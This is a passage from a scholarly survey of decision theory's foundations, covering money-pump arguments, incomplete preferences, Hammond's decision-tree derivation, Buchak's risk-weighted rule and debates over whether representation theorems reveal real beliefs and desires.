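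Donald Hubin's *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) notes that Humean instrumentalism has seemed to some people as ineffective as the king's orders in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The king wants to give only reasonable orders, so he orders his subjects to do what they would have done anyway. The same worry applies to an economist who infers a person's utilities from a choice and then calls the choice rational because it maximises them.

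We can say that the man with toothache failed only if curing it was still his end while he wanted something else more. Korsgaard takes this to show that having an end involves a commitment to it, and that other norms must support that commitment. Unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends, she argues, nothing can require us to take the means to them. If this is right, instrumental reason presupposes both that the agent has ends and that the agent has reason to have them.

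A Humean can accept that the man failed and resist the rest. His wish for a cure may have lasted for weeks and may return tomorrow, so we can call it his end even though fear was stronger this morning. This makes it possible to violate the instrumental principle, but it does not explain why the lasting desire should prevail over the fear. To explain that, the Humean seems to need a norm that favours some desires over others.

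Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, also thinks that people can choose in a way that goes beyond their beliefs and desires, but doubts that choosing an end always means endorsing it. People can be clever in pursuing ends they do not think worth pursuing. A man who believes his affair is wrong may plan it carefully, and if he forgets to book the hotel, he has made an instrumental mistake whether or not he has any reason to pursue the affair. This is a serious problem for Korsgaard's claim that ends need normative support before they can require any means.

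Dreier offered the Humean a different defence in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997). Suppose the man wants a cure and knows that he must see the dentist, but isn't moved to go. We might try to help by giving him a further desire to take the means to his ends. But seeing the dentist is only a means to satisfying that desire too, so if he is never moved to take the means to his ends, he will still stay at home. The instrumental principle therefore can't be one more desire. Dreier thinks Humeans can still accept it as a requirement of reason, because without it a person could not act on any reason that depends on what they want.

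This defence covers taking the means to an end, but not ranking every pair of options or mixing lotteries. It also weakens a common complaint against the axioms, because a Humean who accepts one requirement that doesn't come from any desire cannot reject transitivity merely because it doesn't come from one. Savage's norms of consistency could then be requirements of reason separate from the instrumental principle, though they would need their own justification.

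### Whether a restriction on form restricts ends

Defenders of the axioms often reply that they restrict only the form of a person's preferences. Thoma notes that expected utility theory does not prescribe the content of anyone's ends and "merely rules out certain combinations". *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Peter, who is irrational under the theory if he prefers being unhealthy to being healthy and also the reverse.

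This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the axioms favour selfishness or wealth, since a miser and a saint can both satisfy them. It is also fairly convincing for transitivity, because the renter could rank the flats in any order as long as the preferences don't form a circle.

This defence works less well for continuity and independence. The defender can say that continuity lets the mother care about her child as much as she likes, provided that she does not care infinitely more about the child than about money, but that is the priority she wants to give. Similarly, independence lets the parent with the treat care about who gets it in any way she likes, as long as she doesn't care about how the choice is made, but she does care about that. When an end is about priority or procedure, a rule about the form of preferences also restricts their content.

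Wedgwood argues that the Humean's difficulty is more general, because nothing a Humean can mean by "preference" will reliably satisfy the axioms. If preferences are likings, they can conflict, even in a rational person. Someone may like reading a long work of philosophy because it is illuminating and dislike it because it is hard work. If preferences are choices, they can depend on what else is available. Someone who can't decide between a career in the army and one in the church may regard both as eligible. When an army career with $500 more pay becomes available, the original army career stops being eligible but the church does not, so the person now ranks the church above the original army career, which they didn't do before.

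If preferences are instead expectations of how good each option would be, they satisfy the coherence axioms automatically. For example, if option A has a higher expected value than B, and B has a higher one than C, then A must have a higher one than C. Wedgwood observes that preference and utility then play no role in guiding the choice, because beliefs about what is good guide it. He takes this as a reason to abandon the Humean approach for one in which rational people maximise expected goodness. But this requires a measure of goodness whose average people should maximise, and Wedgwood concedes that it seems rational to be risk-averse about goodness in any familiar sense. Allais could make the same objection to averaging goodness that he made to averaging utility.

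Thoma (2017), *Advice for the Steady*, tries to defend part of the instrumental reading. Decision theorists usually judge an agent's acts by the agent's preferences among outcomes or lotteries. Thoma would judge them by more basic desires for particular features of outcomes, such as the renter's desires for quiet and a short commute. These desires may permit several rankings of the flats, and an agent who switches between the rankings need not be choosing badly. But some people also want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. Thoma argues that such people have an instrumental reason to keep their preferences complete and transitive and to follow the sure-thing principle, because other ways of avoiding losses would frustrate their desire for stability. Jane and the renter would have that reason only if they wanted this stability.

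## Attempts to derive the axioms from an agent's own ends (from 1955)

The renter with the three flats makes no obvious mistake when choosing between two, but over a series of offers she might keep paying to move to a flat she prefers and end up in the one she started with. Defenders of the axioms use such cases to argue that people who break an axiom get less of what they themselves want. Such an argument might persuade Savage's critic, who had no interest in consistency for its own sake. But every version of it needs a further premise about how a rational person makes a series of choices, and most of the disagreement is about these premises.

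### A price on each swap

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S. whose department head offers him a choice between being a full professor with a salary of $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant professorship for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

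Suppose Mr. S. starts with the assistant professorship and the department head charges $25 for each change.

| Swap | Why Mr. S. accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| From assistant to associate | The rank is worth more than $500 | $25 |
| From associate to full | The rank is worth more than $500 | $50 |
| From full to assistant | $1,000 is worth more than the rank | $75 |

He is back in his original job with $75 less, and the department head can start again. As with Ramsey's bettor, the loss counts against him only because he wants the money. Gustafsson notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that someone who doesn't want money would have to give up something else they would rather keep.

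Davidson and colleagues argued that a rational person chooses an option to which they prefer no other, and that Mr. S. cannot do this because, whichever job he takes, he prefers another. They did not base their case on the loss. Their premise is a norm for choosing from all the options at once, so the renter violates it only when all three flats are available. Gustafsson suggests that they may have told the story merely to illustrate this point.

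Davidson and colleagues also considered the objection that people can change their minds between choices. They replied that a job whose value to Mr. S. has changed is a different option from the original job. But Mr. S. could defend his circular preferences with the same reply. This is one reason they thought it better to treat preferences as lasting dispositions and particular choices only as evidence for them.

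### A pump that works on people with foresight

Mr. S. pays three times only if he treats each offer as the last. If he knows the department head's scheme, he can reason backwards from the end, as Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. He would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave him an assistant professor who has paid $75. He would rather remain an associate professor, so he refuses the second swap, having paid only $25 for a job he prefers to the one he had.

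A different series of offers catches him anyway. In a version that Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S. begins as a full professor and hears all the offers in advance:

1. He may pay $25 to keep the full professorship, which ends the offers.
2. If he refuses, he may swap it for the associate professorship, which also ends the offers.
3. If he refuses again, he may swap it for the assistant professorship.

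At the third offer he would take the assistant professorship, because he prefers it to a full professorship. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between an associate and an assistant professorship, and he would choose the associate one. That makes the first offer a choice between a full professorship less $25 and an associate professorship. He pays the $25, although he could have kept his job without paying by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows how to add earlier offers at gradually higher prices until the person pays more than $1 million.

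One might object that Mr. S. does nothing wrong by paying, because he can't stop his later self from taking the assistant professorship. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given Mr. S.'s preferences, but he blames those preferences, since they are the only reason Mr. S. can't keep his job without paying.

The argument relies on the norm that rational preferences never lead an informed person to pay for something they could have kept for free. It also relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the condition that only what a person can still get affects whether it is rational to accept an offer. Without this condition, Mr. S. could refuse the assistant professorship at the end on the grounds that he had already turned down something better.

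The norm against paying needs careful wording, because people who satisfy every axiom can also miss a sure gain. Suppose someone offers you more and more money in an endless series of trades, but you must return it all and pay a penalty if you never stop. Whenever you stop, you would have had more by stopping later. Gustafsson therefore treats being exploited as a sign of irrationality, but doesn't treat failing to choose the best available plan as one by itself.

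Even a successful pump of this kind would not establish transitivity, because it covers only cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Suppose someone likes sweet coffee but can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. They are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but they prefer three to one. Davidson and colleagues argued that such a person would trade three lumps for two and then two for one as equal swaps. But an indifferent person may also decline to swap, so they need not end up with the one lump they like less than three.

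In what Mongin calls the most interesting attempt to extend the argument, Gustafsson replaces the options with lotteries. The idea works as follows for coffee, with the roll of a die deciding the number of lumps:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet F | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Bet G | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Bet H | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

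F is better than G if the die shows 1 or 2, and just as good otherwise. Likewise, G is sometimes better than H and never worse, and H is sometimes better than F and never worse. If the person prefers any bet that is never worse and sometimes better, their preferences form a circle and the Upfront Money Pump applies. That premise seems hard to deny. But the drinker can point out that all three bets, like Cathy's bets on a die, give the same chances of each result, so they count as one lottery in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

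### Options that a person can't compare

Completeness needs a separate argument, because a person who can't compare two options need not have cyclic preferences. Let A be a career in the army, A+ the same career with a $500 bonus, and B a career in the church. Someone might prefer A+ to A but be unable to compare B with either.

They start with A+ and swap it for B, which they don't consider worse. They then swap B for A, which they don't consider worse than B. They have given up $500 for nothing, although neither swap went against a preference. Someone indifferent between A+ and B would avoid this loss, because they would prefer B to A and refuse the second swap.

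This pump fails if the person never takes an option worse than one they have turned down. They turned down A+ when they swapped it for B, and A is worse than A+, so this rule forbids the second swap and they stay with B. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the rule in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a post about whether advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal rule for the same purpose. The formal rule is meant to ensure that nobody can force the agent into a sure loss and that the agent never accepts one voluntarily.

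The rule would restrict Mr. S. more than it restricts a person with incomplete preferences. If he refused the first two offers in the Upfront Money Pump, it would forbid him to take the assistant professorship, because he had already turned down the associate professorship, which he prefers to it. He would have to keep the full professorship even though he prefers the assistant one. A person with incomplete preferences never has to act against a preference in this way, because the rule only settles choices that their preferences leave open.

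Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump fails, but for a different reason. He thinks the person should refuse the first swap as a precaution. Giving up A+ might lead to A, which is worse, and can't lead to anything they prefer to A+. He then builds a pump that exploits cautious people. Suppose the person has the army career and hears these offers in advance:

1. Pay $100 and keep the army career, which ends the offers.
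2. Pay $200 and keep the army career, which ends the offers.
3. Swap the army career for the church for free, which ends the offers.
4. Swap it for the church and pay $100, or keep the army career for free.

If none of these sums is large enough to make the careers comparable, the person might accept or refuse the last offer. A cautious person would therefore accept the third offer, since refusing might lead to the church with a $100 charge and couldn't lead to anything they prefer to the church for free. So the second offer is effectively a choice between the army less $200 and the church, and again they might choose either. At the first offer, a cautious person would therefore pay $100 for a career they could have kept for free, because refusing might cost them $200 and, given what they expect to do later, won't lead to anything they prefer.

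The rule also blocks this pump. The person would not pay $100 for the church at the last offer after turning it down for free, and they would not pay $200 for the army after refusing to pay $100 for it. They can safely refuse the first offer.

Gustafsson discusses a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He doubts that breaking this policy would be irrational. At the last offer, the person can no longer get the church for free, so having turned it down is like a sunk cost. If paying $100 for the church would not be irrational at that point, he argues, the person must allow for it earlier.

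This seems too strong for someone who knows that they will follow the rule. Gustafsson holds that people need to take precautions whatever they believe they will do, so someone certain of never paying the $200 would still have to pay $100 to avoid the possibility. To show that incomplete preferences are irrational, he therefore needs both the norm against exploitation and the norm that people must guard against any later choice that would be rationally acceptable, even one they know they won't make.

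Davidson and colleagues required a person to compare only the options in a given set. They doubted that it makes sense to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. Gustafsson has a good answer to Wedgwood's objection that nobody could have infinitely many preferences. A calculator can work out any sum without storing them all, and completeness might similarly require only that a person have a way of ranking any two options once they consider them.

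### Hammond's decision trees

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence without describing any trades. He started with decision trees, diagrams that show the order in which an agent makes choices and chance events occur, with a consequence at the end of each branch. A rule for choosing states which options are acceptable at every choice point. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain-language summary of the paper, written by an AI model and endorsed by Hammond, with these premises:

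| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism | If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable choices lead to the same consequences in both. |
| Consistency | At each choice point, the agent chooses as if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule covers every finite tree built from the consequences. |
| Continuity | A small change in the odds never makes an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable. |
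| State-independence | A state of the world that doesn't affect what the agent receives doesn't affect the choice. |

The first three premises imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Adding continuity implies that the agent maximises expected utility. Adding state-independence and two technical assumptions also yields the agent's own probabilities for uncertain states.

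Independence follows from a comparison of two trees. Let p, q and r be lotteries, and suppose the agent would choose p over q.

1. In one tree, chance moves first. With probability α the agent gets to choose between p and q, and otherwise the agent receives r.
2. If the choice arises, the rest of the tree is just a choice between p and q. By consistency, the agent chooses p.
3. Before chance moves, the agent's behaviour therefore amounts to αp + (1−α)r.
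4. In the other tree, the agent chooses at the outset between αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r. The achievable consequences are the same as in the first tree, with the same probabilities.
5. By consequentialism, the agent must choose αp + (1−α)r here too.

The unrestricted domain allows this comparison for any lotteries and any probability, which gives independence in full.

The premises also constrain the person choosing between the army and the church. From a menu of A+, B and A, they might find A+ and B acceptable, but not A. If they instead first choose whether to take A+ or go on to a choice between B and A, then by consistency both options are acceptable at the later point. They can then reach A through acceptable choices, which consequentialism forbids.

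However, this result shows only that the agent must act as if the ranking were complete, not that the agent must be able to compare every pair of options. As the discussion under Grilo's post points out, under Hammond's rule at least one option must always be acceptable, and the theorem treats two acceptable options as equally good. It therefore can't distinguish an agent who finds them equally good from one who can't compare them and picks either.

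Hammond's 1988 premises did not deal satisfactorily with events of zero probability. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond extends the approach to allow infinitely small probabilities and finds that independence still follows. Hammond (2022) restates the approach in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, again considering all finite decision trees and the smaller trees that remain after each step.

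Hammond assumes continuity, whereas Gustafsson tries to derive it from an argument he describes as almost a money pump. If a mother who will not trade any risk to her child for money would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk, she would also pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, and so on. Someone could collect a fixed sum from her while giving up almost nothing. She does not suffer a sure loss, though, because her payment removes a real risk. Gustafsson allows that valuing one thing infinitely more than another may be exactly what justifies such payments.

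### Buchak's rule and a plan that the agent drops

Independence would be easier to defend if every alternative to expected utility were confused. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak set out a precise alternative that permits Allais's choices. This risk-weighted rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes, from the worst, x₁, to the best, x₃, the score is

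u(x₁) + r(p₂)·(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(p₃)·(u(x₃) − u(x₂)),

where p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better and p₃ is the probability of getting x₃.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is averse to risk, since an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Allais's gambles then score as follows:

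| Gamble | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 2: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| 3: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| 4: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.02 |

The agent prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Allais's prudent person does. Raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the score, but raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. The rule therefore gives extra weight to certainty without counting regret or disappointment as part of the outcomes.

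The same choice can be set up so that chance moves first. The agent has an 89% probability of receiving $1 million. Otherwise, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the certain $1 million is equivalent to Gamble 1, while planning to take the lottery is equivalent to Gamble 2, because 10/11 of 11% is 10%. The agent therefore plans to take the certain $1 million.

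If the 11% event occurs, the certain $1 million still scores 1, but the lottery now scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent drops the plan and takes the lottery. In Hammond's terms, this agent obeys consistency because it evaluates the remaining choice afresh, but violates consequentialism because whether it chooses before or after the chance event affects the result.

The agent may pay to keep itself from dropping the plan, even though dropping it is not a loss in itself. Suppose the agent can sign a binding contract in advance, for a fee that lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.005. The plan scores 0.995 with the contract, while without it the agent expects to end up with Gamble 2, which scores 0.9901. The agent therefore pays and is certain to get $1 million less the fee. It would have received the full $1 million by carrying out the same plan without a contract.

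Gustafsson gives another money pump for people with Allais's preferences, which doesn't depend on what they would choose after the 11% event. A fair coin decides whether a person gets Gamble 2 or Gamble 3. After the toss, they can pay a small fee to swap Gamble 2 for Gamble 1, or Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, and with Allais's preferences they would do so. But before the toss, they have a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether or not they would make the swaps. Someone who foresees paying for a swap would therefore pay a smaller fee before the toss to avoid the offers, even though they could have refused the swaps for free.

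This argument assumes that the person would rather pay a smaller fee for the same chances of the same prizes, and risk aversion gives no reason to reject that. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts an even stronger principle. But the argument also assumes that people must choose according to their preferences among the gambles that remain, and the main replies to Hammond reject this.

### Whether past risks and plans can matter

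In the 1989 paper that introduced the parent and the treat, Machina rejects the idea that an agent should evaluate the rest of a tree as a new problem. He argues that a risk the agent has already faced is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not in the sense of being irrelevant. After the 11% event, the agent may still care that the original prospect was $1 million whatever happened. Only the certain $1 million, not the lottery, completes that prospect.

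Gustafsson answers that the story of the treat does not support this. He counts a treat given after a fair toss as a different outcome, so the mother's preference is about what can still happen, not about branches she can no longer reach. The difficulty, described in the previous section, is that the axioms then require her to rank options nobody could offer.

The philosopher Edward McClennen replied in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that agents can be "resolute". A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently without the plan. The agent with Buchak's rule could then take the certain $1 million after the 11% event without a contract. Mr. S. could plan to refuse every offer and keep his professorship.

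Gustafsson argues that resolute choice loses its appeal once someone explains how the agent keeps to the plan. The explanations he considers include these:

- The agent acts against a current preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference already takes account of everything the agent cares about.
- The agent adopts new preferences that fit the plan. Gustafsson replies that if people must give up their preferences to avoid a loss, the argument against those preferences has succeeded.
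- The agent becomes unable to depart from the plan. Gustafsson compares this to Odysseus having the option of being tied to the mast, which is an extra option that the original problem did not include.
- The agent wants to keep to plans. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to want this for its own sake, because the reasons for adopting a plan may no longer apply when the time comes to carry it out.

The last reply affects the whole project of deriving the axioms from an agent's own ends, because it means that Gustafsson's argument does not start from whatever ends a person happens to have. Someone might simply value doing what they decided to do, or hate paying for what they could have had for free. Either attitude could protect them from a money pump, so Gustafsson has to call both irrational. He acknowledges that this is a "substantial restriction on what can be rationally preferred" and a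 departure from a purely formal decision theory. Broome made a similar concession when he argued that transitivity restricts choices only if some preferences are irrational for their content.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld defends the agent who drops the plan. On his view, the agent could not have carried out the plan without a contract, because the agent would inevitably prefer the lottery when the time came. Paying for the contract was then the best option available, and the agent did nothing wrong. McClennen thinks the agent did go wrong but could have kept to the plan without changing preferences.

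### Which attitudes define the agent's ends

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma argues that these disagreements persist because people use different standards of instrumental rationality. To judge whether an agent chose poor means, we have to know which of the agent's attitudes define its ends. These might include only attitudes to outcomes, or also attitudes to lotteries, such as a desire for certainty for its own sake.

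Suppose first that the agent's ends include getting the best lottery among those still available. Before the chance event, the best way to achieve this is to plan to take the certain $1 million. Afterwards, it is to take the lottery that scores 1.65. The agent serves the current end each time, and the earlier end gives no reason to act differently later. This supports Hammond's premise that the agent should treat the rest of the tree as the whole problem, but not his premise that the order of chance and choice should make no difference.

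Suppose instead that the agent's end is still the best of the lotteries available at the start, as Machina's remark about past risks suggests. Then the agent should take the certain $1 million after the 11% event, because that completes Gamble 1. This supports consequentialism but not the premise that the agent should evaluate the remaining choice afresh.

Hammond needs both premises, but Thoma finds no single account of the agent's ends that supports both. Counting both sets of preferences as ends doesn't help, because the agent would then have to compromise between conflicting ends. Instrumental rationality would not require the agent to remove the conflict by adopting preferences that satisfy independence.

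Counting attitudes to lotteries as ends creates a further problem. If one option gives a better outcome than another in every state of the world, it seems obvious that a person should prefer it, and Buchak's rule implies that they should. But someone who strongly desires certainty for its own sake might prefer a guaranteed $1 to a coin toss that pays $2 or $3. If that desire is one of their ends, we can't criticise the choice as instrumentally irrational. Thoma concludes that anyone who wants general principles for choosing between lotteries should count only attitudes to outcomes as ends.

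By that standard, the agent who pays for the contract has clearly made a mistake, because they end up with $1 million minus the fee when they could have had the full $1 million. But the agent can avoid this mistake without accepting independence. If only outcomes matter, a preference between lotteries is not an end in itself, and instrumental rationality often permits more than one such preference.

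Thoma illustrates this with the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all equally. He can keep 40 cookies or give them up for a coin toss that might win him 100. Thoma thinks either choice could be rational, because it isn't clear which serves his desire for cookies better. But giving up 99 cookies for the same toss would usually be foolish.

The agent with Buchak's rule has the same freedom after the 11% event. Taking the certain $1 million goes against the agent's preference then, but it is still a reasonable way to pursue money. The agent can therefore take it and doesn't need to pay for a contract. Thoma thus agrees with McClennen that the agent can avoid the loss by acting against a preference. Satisfying independence is one good way to avoid such losses, but people who care only about outcomes have other ways.

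Gustafsson would object that acting against an overall preference is irrational whatever the preference is about. This objection relies on a norm about the authority of preferences, which needs its own defence. If preferences between lotteries only express one permissible way of pursuing ends, an agent who acts against one of these preferences need not be pursuing those ends badly. If these preferences are themselves ends, Gustafsson's objection is much stronger, but then the agent who drops the plan has also served an end.

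Thoma's solution is less useful to Mr. S., because his cyclic preferences involve no uncertainty. If his preferences between jobs are his ends, he has to act against one of them to keep the full professorship at the last offer. If his ends are instead salary and rank, and his preferences between jobs are only his way of balancing the two, he can refuse the assistant professorship without making an instrumental mistake, since the full professorship pays less but has a higher rank.

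## Whether utility describes choices or states of mind (from 2000)

Mr. S. can refuse the assistant professorship without making a mistake if his ends are salary and rank and his preferences between jobs are only his way of balancing the two. That defence works only if he has desires distinct from his choices. Thoma (2021) writes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers in the field take preferences, utilities and probabilities to be states of mind, whereas many economists use them only to redescribe choices.

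The representation theorems do not settle whether utility describes choices or states of mind. They prove that we can represent a person who satisfies the axioms as maximising expected utility, but this does not show that the person actually does so. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that we can also represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it is not a human teller.

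### Zynda's alternative numbers

Suppose a woman believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain and to degree 0.7 that it will stay dry. She can bet on rain for a prize worth 10 units of utility, or on dry weather for a prize worth 5. Losing either bet is worth 0. The bets have expected utilities of 3 and 3.5, so she bets on dry weather.

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda replaced every probability p in such a calculation with b = 9p + 1. The woman's 0.3 becomes 3.7 and her 0.7 becomes 7.3. A certainty gets 10 and an impossibility gets 1. These numbers break the laws of probability, since 3.7 and 7.3 add up to 11 although it is certain that one of the two will happen. They also give the wrong answer if we put them into the ordinary rule, so the rule has to change too. The adjusted rule weights each utility by b and then subtracts the utility once:

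score = Σ (b(E)·u − u), summed over the events E that the act depends on.

| | Ordinary rule with p | Ordinary rule with b | Adjusted rule with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 3.7 × 10 = 37 | 37 − 10 = 27 |
| Bet on dry weather | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 7.3 × 5 = 36.5 | 36.5 − 5 = 31.5 |

Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, the adjusted score is always nine times the expected utility. The two rules therefore rank all acts in the same order, and we could not tell from any choice the woman makes whether her degrees of belief are p or b.

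This is a problem for a popular argument about how people ought to believe. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, sets the argument out as follows:

1. An ideally rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent them as maximising expected utility relative to a unique set of probabilities and utilities.
3. If we can represent someone in this way, those probabilities and utilities are the person's actual degrees of belief and desires.
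4. An ideally rational person's degrees of belief therefore obey the laws of probability.

The second step is the theorem, but its uniqueness clause covers only probabilities combined with the expected utility rule. Zynda used different numbers, b, with a different rule, so something other than the theorem has to support the third step. The claim that people ought to maximise expected utility has the same gap, because someone could satisfy all the axioms by following Zynda's rule. Zynda thought the argument could survive if we stop treating degrees of belief as fully real and choose the probabilities, p, over b for convenience.

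### When two sets of numbers describe one state of mind

One reply is that p and b are the same beliefs in different notation. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft, argues for this by comparing belief with length. Rods of 1 and 2 metres laid end to end measure 3 metres. We could instead assign each rod 10 to the power of its length, which gives 10 and 100, and multiply to get 1,000 for the pair. The rods are the same, and we have only replaced adding with multiplying. In Zynda's notation, if it can't both rain and snow, we find the number for "rain or snow" by adding the numbers for rain and for snow and subtracting 1. The woman's beliefs obey the laws of probability as rewritten in this notation.

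The draft also describes rivals that are more than notation. All three of these women make the same choices:

| | Belief in rain | Belief in dry weather | Other attitudes | Bet on rain | Bet on dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.3 | 0.7 | None | 3 | 3.5 |
| Beth | 0.55 | 0.84 | Averse to risk, so she squares each degree of belief before using it as a weight | 3 | 3.5 |
| Carol | 0.5 | 0.5 | Values any prize 0.6 times as much in rain and 1.4 times as much in dry weather | 3 | 3.5 |

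Beth uses Buchak's rule from the previous section, and her degrees of belief are the square roots of Ann's. Carol thinks the chance of rain is one half, but she values a prize more on a dry day. The three women would give different answers if we asked them how likely rain is, and they might pack differently for a walk.

The draft's test is whether we can translate one theory into the other piece by piece, so that each belief has one counterpart, each utility has one counterpart, and any beliefs can still go with any utilities. Zynda's numbers pass this test. Carol's fail because a prize that has one utility for Ann, 10, has two for Carol, 6 in rain and 14 in dry weather. Beth's fail because Ann's degree of belief corresponds to two things in Beth, a degree of belief and an attitude to risk.

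If this is right, Beth and Carol show that the woman's state of mind is open to doubt, but Zynda's own example does not. The draft reaches a similar conclusion, since it holds that having certain degrees of belief involves more than having preferences that fit them.

### Christensen's reply

Christensen also denies that preferences settle what someone believes. Beliefs have effects unrelated to choice. An athlete plays badly because he is not confident of success, and a character in a film grows more frightened as he becomes more certain that a stranger is in the house. Patients who are confident that they have taken an effective medicine often improve. Defining a degree of belief only by its effect on preference leaves unexplained why a person who would bet that there is an intruder is also afraid.

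He adds that we can imagine someone who cares less and less about everything until she has no preferences at all, and that she would not lose her beliefs as a result. On this view, the laws of probability could still apply to her beliefs, even though she would have no preferences for the axioms of preference to apply to.

A psychological finding that only people with coherent beliefs have consistent preferences would not show that coherent beliefs are rational. Psychologists might equally find that only people with paranoid delusions have consistent preferences, and nobody would conclude that the delusions were rational.

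Christensen therefore replaces the third step of the argument with a norm he calls Informed Preference. An ideally rational person prefers getting a prize if B happens over getting the same prize if A happens if and only if she thinks B is more probable than A. Savage used a condition like this to define "more probable". Christensen treats it as a norm people can violate, so someone's preferences can fail to match her beliefs. He thinks that this norm, the axioms and the theorem together support the laws of probability, though he doesn't regard the argument as conclusive.

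Meacham and Weisberg object that the conclusion does not follow, because Informed Preference concerns only the order of a person's degrees of belief. For example, replacing each p below 1 with 1/(1−p) − 2 turns 0.3 into about −0.57, 0.5 into 0 and 0.7 into about 1.33. The order is the same, so the norm is satisfied, but the new numbers are not probabilities. Beth's degrees of belief can't be dismissed as another change of notation, as this example might be. She prefers a prize on the likelier event and her preferences satisfy every axiom, yet her degrees of belief in rain and in dry weather add up to more than 1.

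A defender could retreat to the claim that only the order of a person's beliefs is real. The axioms would then support three modest rules, which Meacham and Weisberg take from the statistician Bruno de Finetti:

- A logical truth is more likely than a contradiction.
- Nothing is more likely than a logical truth or less likely than a contradiction.
- Two events keep their order when we add the same alternative to each, provided that it can't occur together with either. If rain is likelier than snow, "rain or a clear sky" is likelier than "snow or a clear sky".

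Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. You could decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. This is probably because your confidence differs much more between the first two propositions than between the second two, and a ranking alone doesn't show the size of these differences. They also find de Finetti's rules more plausible than the axioms of preference, so deriving the rules from those axioms would convince few people who doubted the rules.

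Christensen has a second argument that doesn't use the axioms of preference. Suppose a "simple agent", who values only money and values every dollar equally, believes to degree 1/3 that it will rain and to degree 1/3 that it won't. The first belief makes it fair for him to accept a bet that wins $1 if it stays dry and loses $2 if it rains, and the second makes it fair to accept a bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $2 if it stays dry. Together the two bets lose $1 whether or not it rains.

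As with Ramsey's bettor, one could answer that the loss matters only to someone who minds it. Christensen can accept this, because he uses the simple agent's love of money only to reveal a fault in the beliefs, which would be there in someone with other ends or none. But his argument assumes that beliefs justify bets in the way he describes, and that bets which are fair separately should be fair together. Somebody who saw nothing wrong with the two beliefs could reject either assumption.

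### Meacham and Weisberg's two targets

Philosophers have used representation theorems to say what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to justify the norms that people should have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can do neither.

They argue against the first use by imagining that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain course of action would endanger her, yet he prefers to keep her safe and acts accordingly. A representation theorem applied to his preferences still yields the probabilities and utilities he had before the blow, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

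Davidson or Lewis could reply that the case is impossible, because someone who reliably protects Adler does not want her harmed. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply supplements the theorem with a claim about the mind, and they ask what kind of claim it is.

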